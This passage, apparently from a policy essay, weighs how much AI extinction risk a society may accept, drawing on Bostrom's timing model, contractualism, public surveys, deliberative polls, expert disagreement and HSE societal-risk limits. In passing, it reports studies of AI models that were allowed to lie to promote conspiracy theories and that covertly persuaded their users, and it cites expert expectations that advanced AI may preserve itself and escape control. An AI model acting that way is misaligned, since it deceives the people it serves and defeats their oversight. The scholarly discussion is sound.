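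Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year of life less than the one before. His model uses a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of research in health economics. At that curvature, a person would refuse a coin flip between death and doubling their remaining years, but would accept up to a 40% chance of death for the same gain. To add 20 years to a remaining 40, they would accept up to a 26% chance. The Australians who refused even 1% had a better offer than that, so this adjustment does not come close to explaining their answers.

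### Whose deaths make waiting costly

Bostrom notes that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. The table uses his basic timing formula to show how much this matters, assuming the same 50% starting risk and 5% yearly safety progress, and a constant yearly chance of dying for each person.

| Whose interests count | What a year's wait risks | Launch when the extinction risk is | Wait |
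|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 10% chance of dying | 50% (anything below 66%) | none |
| The average living person, with 40 years left | 2.5% chance of dying | 32% | 9 years |
| A child with 70 years left | 1.4% chance of dying | 21% | 17 years |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 2% | 64 years |

The last row applies the formula to the total view. If babies keep replacing the people who die, a delay reduces total wellbeing only slightly unless something else destroys humanity first. That risk is assumed here to be 0.1% a year, and a successful launch would remove it. In Damon Binder's 2021 model of this trade-off, a planner who counts only living people would launch 55 years before one who counts everybody, at more than sixteen times the risk, even with identical forecasts about AI.

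Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst-off shortens the wait further, because poor and sick people have less to lose and less time left. But he ends by saying the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. For example, a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or become permanent. He tentatively summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach advanced AI quickly and then be prepared to slow down as they scale it up and deploy it.

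In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom make the case for rushing ahead while denying responsibility for it, and worries that AI executives or policymakers might take the results literally. This is partly unfair, since Bostrom limits the paper to "existing people" in its subtitle and leaves the wider view for later work. But Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't address consent and that it misrepresents existing people, most of whom care about more than their own health and lifespan. Häggström cares about future generations, and finds that the analysis leaves this concern out altogether.

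Another critic tested Bostrom's model using one of his footnotes, where he writes that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan horrifying, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but they appeal to values that a life expectancy calculation leaves out.

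### Can we wrong people who never exist?

Scanlon's contractualism excludes future people in a similar way, because it allows people to object to a principle only on their own behalf. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. Finneron-Burns accepts only the last two, the harms to existing people, as reasons a contractualist can use.

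The argument is that we wrong people by ignoring their interests, and a person we never create has no interests. Such a person also bears no burden, because they never exist. Finneron-Burns adds that if merely possible people had claims like ours, almost everything we did would be wrong. For example, a couple who went to the cinema instead of conceiving a child would have wronged that child.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply with an idea from Parfit's last paper. A happy life can be good for the person who lives it even though non-existence wouldn't have been worse for them, so we can fail to benefit someone by not creating them. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that we have reason not to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery, and think we can likewise have reason to create a child who would be glad to be alive.

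Finneron-Burns could answer that the miserable child would exist and could complain, whereas a happy child who is never born could not. Beard and Kaczmarek think this gives burdens too much weight relative to benefits. They also deny that a possible person's claim must count as much as a living person's. This avoids condemning the couple at the cinema but doesn't settle how much the claim should count.

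Even if they are right, contractualism still differs from the total view because it compares complaints one at a time, so 10¹⁶ weak claims to exist needn't outweigh one living person's claim not to die. An AI that killed everybody would still wrong the living on every version of the theory. If only the living have complaints, the main objection to a 1% limit concerns people who refuse it, and the loss of future generations adds no further objection.

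Another reason to care about humanity's survival, which Frick defends, is that humanity is valuable in itself for its reasoning, art and science, much as a great work of art might be. Extinction would destroy that value even if nobody had a right to be born. But this view also makes extinction harder to define. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman alive but unable to rebuild the population, and a virus that leaves everybody alive but unable to reason. Neither is extinction in the ordinary sense, though many people would find either almost as bad. A survey question about only the death of all humans would not cover these cases.

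### What people think extinction would cost

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. People who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Choosing the last two meant finding extinction *uniquely bad*, since going from no catastrophe to 80% adds far more deaths than going from 80% to 100%.

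The researchers gave different groups different versions of the question. One version reminded people that humanity could have a long future if it survived. Another described that future as very long and better than today in every way. These are the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
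|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the future | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long, very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The British study had 1,251 participants, the American one 855 and the student one 196, counting some who saw two other versions. When the victims were zebras, the figures rose to 44% in Britain and 35% in America. When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the figure was 47% in Britain but only 29% in America, not clearly different from the 19% among those who saw no mention of the future.

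Schubert and colleagues conclude that unless something draws people's attention to the long-term consequences, they focus on the victims and overlook those consequences. Still, in a separate study of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and most felt strongly that it should be prevented. But when asked whether adding a happy person makes the world better, the same Americans averaged 4.45 out of 7, close to neutral. The public doesn't seem firmly committed to either the total view or the person-affecting view.

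Nobody in these studies said how much risk they would accept. Someone may think extinction is only slightly worse than losing 80% of humanity and still refuse a 1% chance of either. The results do show that a pollster can't assume people have future generations in mind when they answer. Mentioning the future would help, but how it is described matters. If people believe that only AI can bring about a wonderful future, telling them about one might make them more willing to accept the risk.

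### Letting someone speak for the future

The simplest remedy is to rely on living people's concern for those who come later. Econlib's review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* attributes a strong version of this position to the law professor Eric Posner. In this version, only living citizens' interests count in a democracy, and they decide whether to consider their descendants.

Concern for descendants can have large effects. Counting one future generation nearly doubled the best safety budget in Jones's spending model, and Shulman and Thornley also allow policy to reflect what citizens would give up for descendants. This concern also fits the person-affecting view, because people who exist now may badly want humanity to survive them. Bostrom suspects that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren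 would accept a faster launch for their grandparents'. That may be true among the living, but concern for people not yet born can't be offset in this way, because they have no grandparents they can ask us to save.

But people's preferences about future generations aren't the same as those generations' interests. If a generation stopped caring about its descendants, its members would say in a survey that risking their descendants' existence was fine. Concern also tends to weaken with distance in time, so people may represent their grandchildren's interests quite well but barely represent those of people in the year 3000. Critics of Bostrom cite rules for storing nuclear waste as evidence that governments care about the distant future. Bostrom answers that governments spend much more on the present population and often leave later generations with debt.

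A government could instead appoint a guardian for future people. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes but can't overrule them. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006. A guardian for AI could make a government explain what it assumed about later generations, or ask for a delay while researchers studied a danger. But a guardian can't ask future people how much risk to accept, so the limit they chose would mostly reflect their own ethics. A guardian who held the total view might wait 64 years in the example above, while one who held a person-affecting view would say that most future people had no claim.

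In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. This would count children, who are at risk but whom adult surveys leave out. It might also encourage patience, since in Bostrom's basic model a child with 70 years left to live would wait about twice as long as the average person. But parents might use the extra votes for their own interests. And because children are already alive, their votes would represent more of the present generation's future but not later generations.

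The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped develop Future Design, an approach used in Japan in which some participants speak as if they were future residents. In 2015 the town of Yahaba used it to plan for 2060. Residents who spoke as themselves tended to concentrate on current problems, while those who spoke as residents of 2060 were more willing to propose difficult long-term projects. In a laboratory version, small groups chose between taking more money now and leaving more for later groups. They left more 60% of the time when one member had to speak for the later groups, and 28% of the time otherwise.

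Role-playing future people could help with decisions about water pipes or public debt, where people will be around to live with the results. For extinction risk, the exercise is biased, because anyone who speaks as a resident of 2100 assumes that humanity survived. If AI has made that world rich and healthy, its imaginary residents will be glad that their ancestors took the risk, however large it was. Participants would also have to consider futures in which humanity died out.

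## The case for counting only informed preferences, or deferring to experts

Even people who answer surveys have mostly given AI little thought. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that organisers ran in French-speaking Switzerland before an assembly in November 2025. Of the 734 respondents, 53% said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI. The true share is probably higher, because only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little. If a pollster asked these people for the highest extinction risk they would accept, many might make up a number and give a different one a week later.

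Some people think the public's uninformed answers about acceptable risk should carry little weight. They think a government should instead go by what people would want if they understood the choice, or let those who already understand it decide. A government that corrects for people's mistakes still bases its decision on their values, but one that defers to experts may replace those values with the experts' own.

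### What people would want if they knew more

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished *manifest preferences* from *true preferences* in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Manifest preferences are the ones people show by their behaviour, including those based on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are what the same people would want if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Someone who drinks poison in the belief that it is water has a manifest preference for the poison and a true preference for water. Harsanyi thought social policy should follow people's true preferences.

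One person might accept a 5% risk of extinction because they think "extinction" means losing most jobs, and another might refuse a one-in-a-million risk because they think a million is smaller than a thousand. Correcting these mistakes would help both people get what they want, so it hardly seems disrespectful.

Other preferences seem to deserve no weight even though no amount of information would change them. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that if only satisfaction counts, there is no basis for distinguishing between feeding a starving person and indulging that person's sadism. Goodin proposes "laundering" preferences, which means removing the objectionable ones before counting the rest. The economist Bierbrauer illustrates the idea with Harry and Draco sharing a cake at Hogwarts. If a planner counts Draco's envy as a real loss of wellbeing, the planner rewards that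 envy with a bigger piece.

A few respondents to a survey about AI might accept certain extinction because they think humanity deserves it. If 2% of respondents answered 100% for that reason, they would add about two percentage points to the average, which is more risk than many other respondents would accept.

Bierbrauer explains that, for Goodin, laundering preferences often needs no paternalistic defence, because it can follow what people really want. For example, someone may feel envy and wish they didn't. This justification doesn't apply to a contented misanthrope, who doesn't wish to feel differently. Anyone who leaves out the misanthrope's answer is making a moral judgement about it, however well informed the misanthrope is.

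### Who decides what counts as informed?

Nobody can observe a fully informed preference. Full information about AI would include the actual chance of extinction, which nobody knows, and what it is like to live for 200 years. A survey can only record what people say after learning a little more, and they may change their minds again as they keep learning.

People may not have a true preference to find. Charles Jones's own tolerance went from about 0.5% to perhaps 25% during one talk. It would be odd to insist that either number was Jones's true tolerance all along. The second might have been different if Jones had thought about grandchildren before cancer, and careful reasoning doesn't require either order.

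Giving people information can also steer them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise people's belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it, so people's sense of having learned something is poor evidence that they have.

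Telling the model to say only accurate things made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But an organiser can also steer people by choosing which true things to tell them. In research by Schubert and colleagues, reminding British adults that humanity could have a long future more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

The amount of information matters too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, apparently because they supplied more information faster. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it only when it had to write at human speed and length.

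The setting may matter even more. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed 3,160 people. A chatbot that spent eight weeks quietly arguing against its users' view of an economic policy moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Kalla finds this reassuring because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But people who attend a briefing on AI risk have agreed to listen, much like the people whose opinions moved by 21 points.

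The people who write the briefing therefore have a lot of power, and so do those who decide which answers count as informed. Southern US states once required literacy tests for voting. Local officials picked the questions and marked the answers, and they used the tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress intervened in 1965. An AI company might require people to know something about how neural networks learn, while a campaigner might require them to know the main arguments that AI could cause human extinction. Both tests sound reasonable, but different people would pass them.

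### Mistakes about the arithmetic of survival

Some mistakes are easier to identify because they are mathematical. To survive, humanity has to get through every danger it faces, so its overall chance is found by multiplying the chances of surviving each one. Suppose it has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, which makes 1.6% overall. A government can afford one of two projects:

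- Raising the 4% to 9% gives 9% × 40% = 3.6%.
- Raising the 40% to 80% gives 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

Raising the chance of surviving the worse danger by five percentage points helps more than raising the chance of surviving the other by 40, because it more than doubles the overall chance of survival.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave problems of this kind to 2,072 Americans. Each participant played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three dangers. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce it. They sensibly gave more to dangers that money could do more about, but divided the budget too evenly and gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when the researchers described the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster,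 or told them how many times larger each chance of survival could become.

That last piece of help seems to have confused people. With it, 59% failed a check of whether they were following the task, compared with about 34% without it. The researchers recruited about 3,600 people and excluded more than four in ten, mostly for failing this check. Such exclusions are normal in an experiment, but a government that ignored the risk tolerance of four in ten citizens because they failed a maths problem would in effect be imposing a literacy test for voters.

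The experiment asked people to divide a budget, so it doesn't show how much risk they would accept or whether they would choose that level badly. The multiplication also matters less when survival is likely. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving asteroids, one extra percentage point on AI gives 91% × 99% = 90.09%, while one on asteroids gives 90% × 100% = 90%. People who ignored the multiplication would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in the overall chance of survival. They could still waste a lot of money by spreading it evenly across dangers that spending reduces by different amounts.

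Elga and colleagues suggest showing people complete plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk. Showing the overall risk would also help when asking people about their risk tolerance. For example, a pollster could tell them how quickly a 2% risk from each new AI model adds up.

### Is the public's fear a mistake?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the public makes so many mistakes about risk that governments should rely heavily on experts to correct them. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work, he argued that people overestimate dangers they can easily picture and pay little attention to the odds when a danger is frightening enough.

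Sunstein has cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the bad outcome was losing $20, people would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. If people react to extinction as they do to the shock, their answers will hardly depend on the probability, and a limit based on those answers won't mean much.

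The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people can disagree with experts about a risk without being wrong about the number of deaths. In one study, he and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. Yet these laypeople thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than almost anything else on the list. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, whereas the laypeople also cared whether a danger was dreadful, new, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or unfairly distributed.

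AI extinction does badly on nearly all of these. Someone might accept a 1% chance of death from a natural disaster but refuse the same chance from AI because a few companies are creating the danger and will collect much of the profit, an objection that better statistics wouldn't resolve.

In 2006 Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues criticised Sunstein's book in a review, *Fear of Democracy*. They argued that people's views about danger reflect the kind of society they want. Individualists, for example, tend to doubt environmental risks that would justify restricting business, while egalitarians who distrust business take those risks more seriously. Experts who override these views may therefore also override people's vision of a good society. Sunstein replied that people's values can distort their judgement of the facts, and that a democracy should respond to the values but not the errors.

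Sunstein's reply is convincing about people's estimates of the risk, since disliking tech billionaires is no evidence that AI will escape human control. His reply is less convincing about stated tolerance, because a tolerance question gives the probability and the respondent only has to say whether they would accept it. Someone who says no because the risk is unfair hasn't made a factual error.

Some evidence also suggests that experts and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and compared their answers with a 2023 poll of the British public. Both groups' top three harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public thought AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with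 fewer than 1% of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues say it is a mistake to attribute public mistrust of a technology to ignorance. The researchers know more about what AI can do, but they may also expect to receive a larger share of its benefits.

### What changes when people learn more

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, come closest to measuring informed preferences. Organisers poll a representative sample, give participants balanced information, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then poll them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially.

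Deliberation can't remove the organisers' influence. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that participants still choose from options somebody else has fixed, which was one of Hansson's objections to asking for informed consent. Participants also influence one another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that groups tend to move towards the positions their members support in discussion, especially when speakers justify those positions well.

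One study measured opinions before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026, though the event was much less balanced than a deliberative poll. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book's argument. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

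They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most:

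| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' average fell because of just two people. The audience was also far from typical. About 180 people chose to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and only 89 completed both surveys. Even before the talk, their median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may also have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous.

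Deliberative polls can move people in the opposite direction, making them more optimistic about AI. The effect probably depends on the subject. In one recent poll, Stanford researchers and Meta, which makes AI chatbots, asked people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. A discussion like that may leave people with a very different impression of AI than a talk about extinction would, even if everything they hear in both is accurate.

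Other recent exercises have mostly been about everyday uses of AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met for Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that affect things like jobs, health care and housing. The organisers compared them with 340 people who didn't take part. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents for the lab's *People Shaping AI*. They preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent finalised it. Stanford's announcement doesn't include the number of people who changed their minds.

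*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that, after discussion at a workshop in Taiwan, 53.1% of participants had changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30% had changed their position on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. These figures count changes in both directions, so the average opinion may have changed much less.

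The Swiss assembly brought 40 citizens together for four days. The organisers had written to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 177 volunteered. The volunteers were more educated and slightly less right-wing than the people who only answered the survey, and the organisers partly corrected for this when they drew the final 40. The assembly produced 20 proposals on subjects such as a federal AI office, education and labels for human-made work. California opened a consultation to every resident in May 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists three main themes: making companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use.

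These exercises provide very little evidence of how much extinction risk people would accept after learning more. The Harvard survey had no question about tolerance. Someone who left that event with a higher estimate of the risk might still have been willing to accept as much risk as before.

Researchers could test the idea of an informed tolerance by dividing a random sample into two groups and giving each a different accurate briefing, with the two briefings written by people who disagree about AI. If both groups ended up with similar tolerances, the result would deserve much more weight than an ordinary poll. If each group moved towards the views of whoever wrote its briefing, the result would mostly be evidence that briefings are persuasive.

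### Which experts?

A government could defer to experts instead of informing the public, but it would have to choose which experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to act more like an agent that tries to preserve itself and may escape control.

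Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts knew the least about concepts like this, while the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A panel of engineers would therefore probably give more reassuring advice than a panel of safety researchers. However, the survey was small, only about 10% of those invited responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

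Discussion doesn't necessarily lead experts to agree. One project recruited 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for such probabilities, because doing so treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. The others may still have thought extinction possible, since a researcher can give it a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

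Experts also disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Field asked experts when we should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 23% said as fast as possible, 28% said soon, 42% said eventually but not soon, and 7% said never. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So at least a quarter of the experts wanted this technology soon or as fast as possible even though they thought its catastrophic risks deserved concern.

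Knowing how AI works doesn't by itself give those experts, or the AI companies, the authority to accept the risk for everyone else. Economists and philosophers have a better claim to expertise about the trade-off, because they have worked through what follows from different values. But the break-even risks they have calculated range from 0.001% to about 97%, depending on the values they start from. They can help people see what their own values imply, but they can't prove which values are right.

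### Experts estimate and the public decides

Many people would have experts estimate the risk and the public decide how much is acceptable. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes a version of this in which citizens' assemblies would decide what society values and how much risk it will bear. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, a task that often requires speed and sensitive information. An assembly could also set limits on emergency action in advance and later judge whether officials had respected them.

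This is better than letting either group do everything, and much better than the present arrangement, which Landemore and Tang object to because it lets AI companies set their own limits.

But the public's job of setting the limit is hard to separate from the experts' job of estimating the risk when the experts disagree. Suppose an assembly sets a limit of 5%, half the experts put the risk at 20%, and the other half put it at 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%, which is over the limit, so development should stop. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use because it gives less weight to extreme high estimates, is about 1.5%, which would allow development to continue. Choosing between these averages is partly a choice about how cautious to be, and the public was supposed to make that choice.

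Experts also make value judgements when they decide what to estimate. They could count only the death of all humans, or also a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines. If an assembly sets a risk limit with one of these definitions in mind, experts could apply it to the other.

The public, in turn, needs facts before it can choose a limit. Citizens may accept a 2% risk if waiting wouldn't make AI any safer, but refuse it if a 10-year delay would cut the risk to 0.2%. They would have to get those figures from the same experts who disagree about much else, and an expert who exaggerated the benefits of waiting could change the assembly's decision without mentioning values.

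An assembly could deal with some of this by deciding in advance how to handle disagreement, for example by requiring development to stop if a quarter of an agreed panel puts the risk above 1%. Officials would then not have to choose an average, but somebody would still have to choose the panel, and the engineers and safety researchers in Field's survey gave very different answers.

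## Whether a risk people accept for themselves is one a society may accept

Suppose a well-informed assembly accepted a 1-in-1,000 risk of death in exchange for the benefits of AI. Two different projects would meet that limit. In one, each of the world's 8 billion people faces a separate 1-in-1,000 risk, as if everyone took a medicine that occasionally kills. In the other, a *common-fate gamble*, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everybody dies together.

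Both projects expose each person to the same risk, and both would kill 8 million people on average. But the medicine would almost certainly kill between 7.99 and 8.01 million people, about as many as die worldwide every seven weeks, while the common-fate gamble would kill either nobody or everybody.

People who care only about their own survival have no reason to prefer one project to the other, so their personal risk tolerance can't show which project a society should allow. This matters because extinction would kill everyone together, while the value of a statistical life is estimated from wages for risky jobs and purchases of smoke alarms, which involve risks people face separately.

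### Is it worse if everyone dies together?

After 8 million separate deaths from the medicine, doctors could find out why it killed people and withdraw it. The survivors could look after the orphans and have more children. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to recover or learn from the mistake. Anyone who values future generations has a further reason to consider this gamble worse.

The difference grows if society takes the risk repeatedly. Humanity could take the medicine every year and survive indefinitely, because well over 100 million babies are born each year. If it took the common-fate gamble every year instead, it would have only a 37% chance of still existing after 1,000 years.

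Some considerations favor the gamble. A minister who approved the medicine would know that about 8 million people were going to die, whereas approving the gamble would carry a 99.9% chance of harming nobody. The economist Richard Zeckhauser observed that there is less grief when whole families and communities die together, and extinction would leave no one to grieve.

There is also a moral objection to treating mass death as worse than the same number of separate deaths. If a government could remove either a risk that kills people separately, 10 million on average, or a common-fate gamble that kills 8 million on average, removing the gamble would mean 2 million more deaths on average. The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues thought officials had a duty to save as many lives as possible, however people die. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, replies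 that nobody applies this rule consistently, since it would rule out all public spending that doesn't lengthen lives.

A better reply is that extinction destroys humanity's future as well as the lives of its victims. Someone can value every life equally, however it ends, and still count the loss of that future as an additional harm. This wouldn't justify giving extra weight to deaths in a plane crash, because the rest of society survives.

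Linnerooth-Bayer separates this dislike of large death tolls from a dislike of having one event decide everybody's fate. Drivers can reduce their own risk by driving carefully, or at least believe they can, but no personal precaution helps against a reactor meltdown. People can object to this loss of control without thinking that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents.

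Not knowing whether something is harmful can also partly link people's risks. Linnerooth-Bayer borrows an example with two drugs. One gives each patient a 1-in-1,000 chance of cancer. The other is probably harmless, but there is a 10% chance that it gives each patient a 1-in-100 chance of cancer. A patient's overall risk is the same with either drug. But if all 8 billion people took the uncertain one, there would be a 90% chance of no cancers and a 10% chance of about 80 million. AI may be similar, because many systems could depend on the same safety method, which may work for all of them or none.

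### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) already treats *societal risk*, the risk of many deaths in one event, separately from each individual's chance of dying. The HSE uses a graph called an FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, how often accidents kill at least that many people. A regulator can draw a limit on the graph and object to any site whose curve rises above it.

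HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) calls an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose a chemical plant has 10,000 neighbours and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 of them. Each neighbour's yearly risk is 1 in 200,000, a twentieth of the maximum HSE allows for a member of the public. But the accident is five times as likely as the societal limit permits, so the plant fails even though every individual's risk is acceptable.

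HSE derived this limit from a political decision. Parliament discussed the danger from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. This is one way for a democracy to set a risk limit without asking people how much risk they would accept.

The limit is less strict in practice. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for such sites, describes a policy of not forcing operators to reduce purely societal risks. Instead, HSE asks operators to take cheap measures voluntarily and expects larger improvements when old plants need replacing.

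If the permitted chance falls in proportion to the death toll, HSE's limit for an event that kills 8 billion people would be 1 in 800 billion a year. Extra aversion to mass death would make the limit even stricter. No safety test could show that an AI system meets this standard, and the extinction risk from asteroids probably exceeds it already. HSE warns that its limit may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so it can't settle how much risk from AI is acceptable.

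HSE also believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. An American judge took a similar view in a dispute that Linnerooth-Bayer describes. New York City had banned large shipments of radioactive material from its roads, and the US Department of Transportation overrode the ban. A government study put the chance of the worst credible accident at about one in a million and its toll at about 1,800 deaths, nearly all from later cancers, which gives an average of 0.002 deaths. The study left out sabotage, which might cause far more deaths. The judge sided with the city in 1982, holding that some consequences are too grave to risk if they are credible at all. An appeals court reversed the decision.

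A rule against taking any credible risk of catastrophe would be hard to apply to AI, because banning AI could also lead to extinction, for instance by leaving humanity less able to stop a pandemic. A government would still have to compare probabilities.

### How fairness can favour the gamble

Most people would rather share a danger equally than concentrate it on a few. Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this preference can conflict with the wish to avoid catastrophes.

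Take two people and three possible plans, each of which kills one person on average:

| Plan | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen person certainly dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each has a separate 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin flip decides for both | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Choosing one of two people to die seems unfair, so a planner may prefer to give each a separate 50% risk. Compared with one certain death, separate risks add a 25% chance of two deaths and a 25% chance of none. A single coin flip that decides whether both die or both live adds another 25 percentage points to each of those chances. If the planner cares only about how many people die and liked the first trade, they should like the second too, and so should prefer the coin flip to both other plans. With 8 billion people, the same planner would choose a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction over a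 separate 1-in-1,000 risk of death for each person.

People who care about fairness don't have to accept this conclusion, and few would. Keeney's planner considers only the number of deaths, so can't prefer separate risks just because nobody has been singled out. Linnerooth-Bayer objects that people reasonably care about how a risk arises as well as its results. Someone who cares about both can share danger equally without wanting a greater chance of mass death. Keeney also assumed that one person's risk was independent of another's, which isn't true of most real catastrophes.

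We can judge fairness *ex ante* or *ex post*, as contractualists do with complaints, and *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* treats the two separately. The medicine is fair beforehand, because everyone has the same chance of dying, but unfair afterwards, because 8 million people are dead while everyone else benefits. The common-fate gamble is fair at both times, since either everyone lives or everyone dies.

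Sharing the risk equally isn't much of an argument for taking it, though. A shelter that could protect a few thousand people from a hostile AI would be unfair to everyone outside, both before and after a disaster. But it might save humanity, and closing it to make the risk equal would help nobody.

It is unclear whether the public has a special aversion to catastrophes. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a study prompted by Keeney's paper, most people seemed to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about spreading risk evenly. But Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed research on many kinds of social risk and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it. Schubert and colleagues similarly found that most people didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad unless something reminded them of the future.

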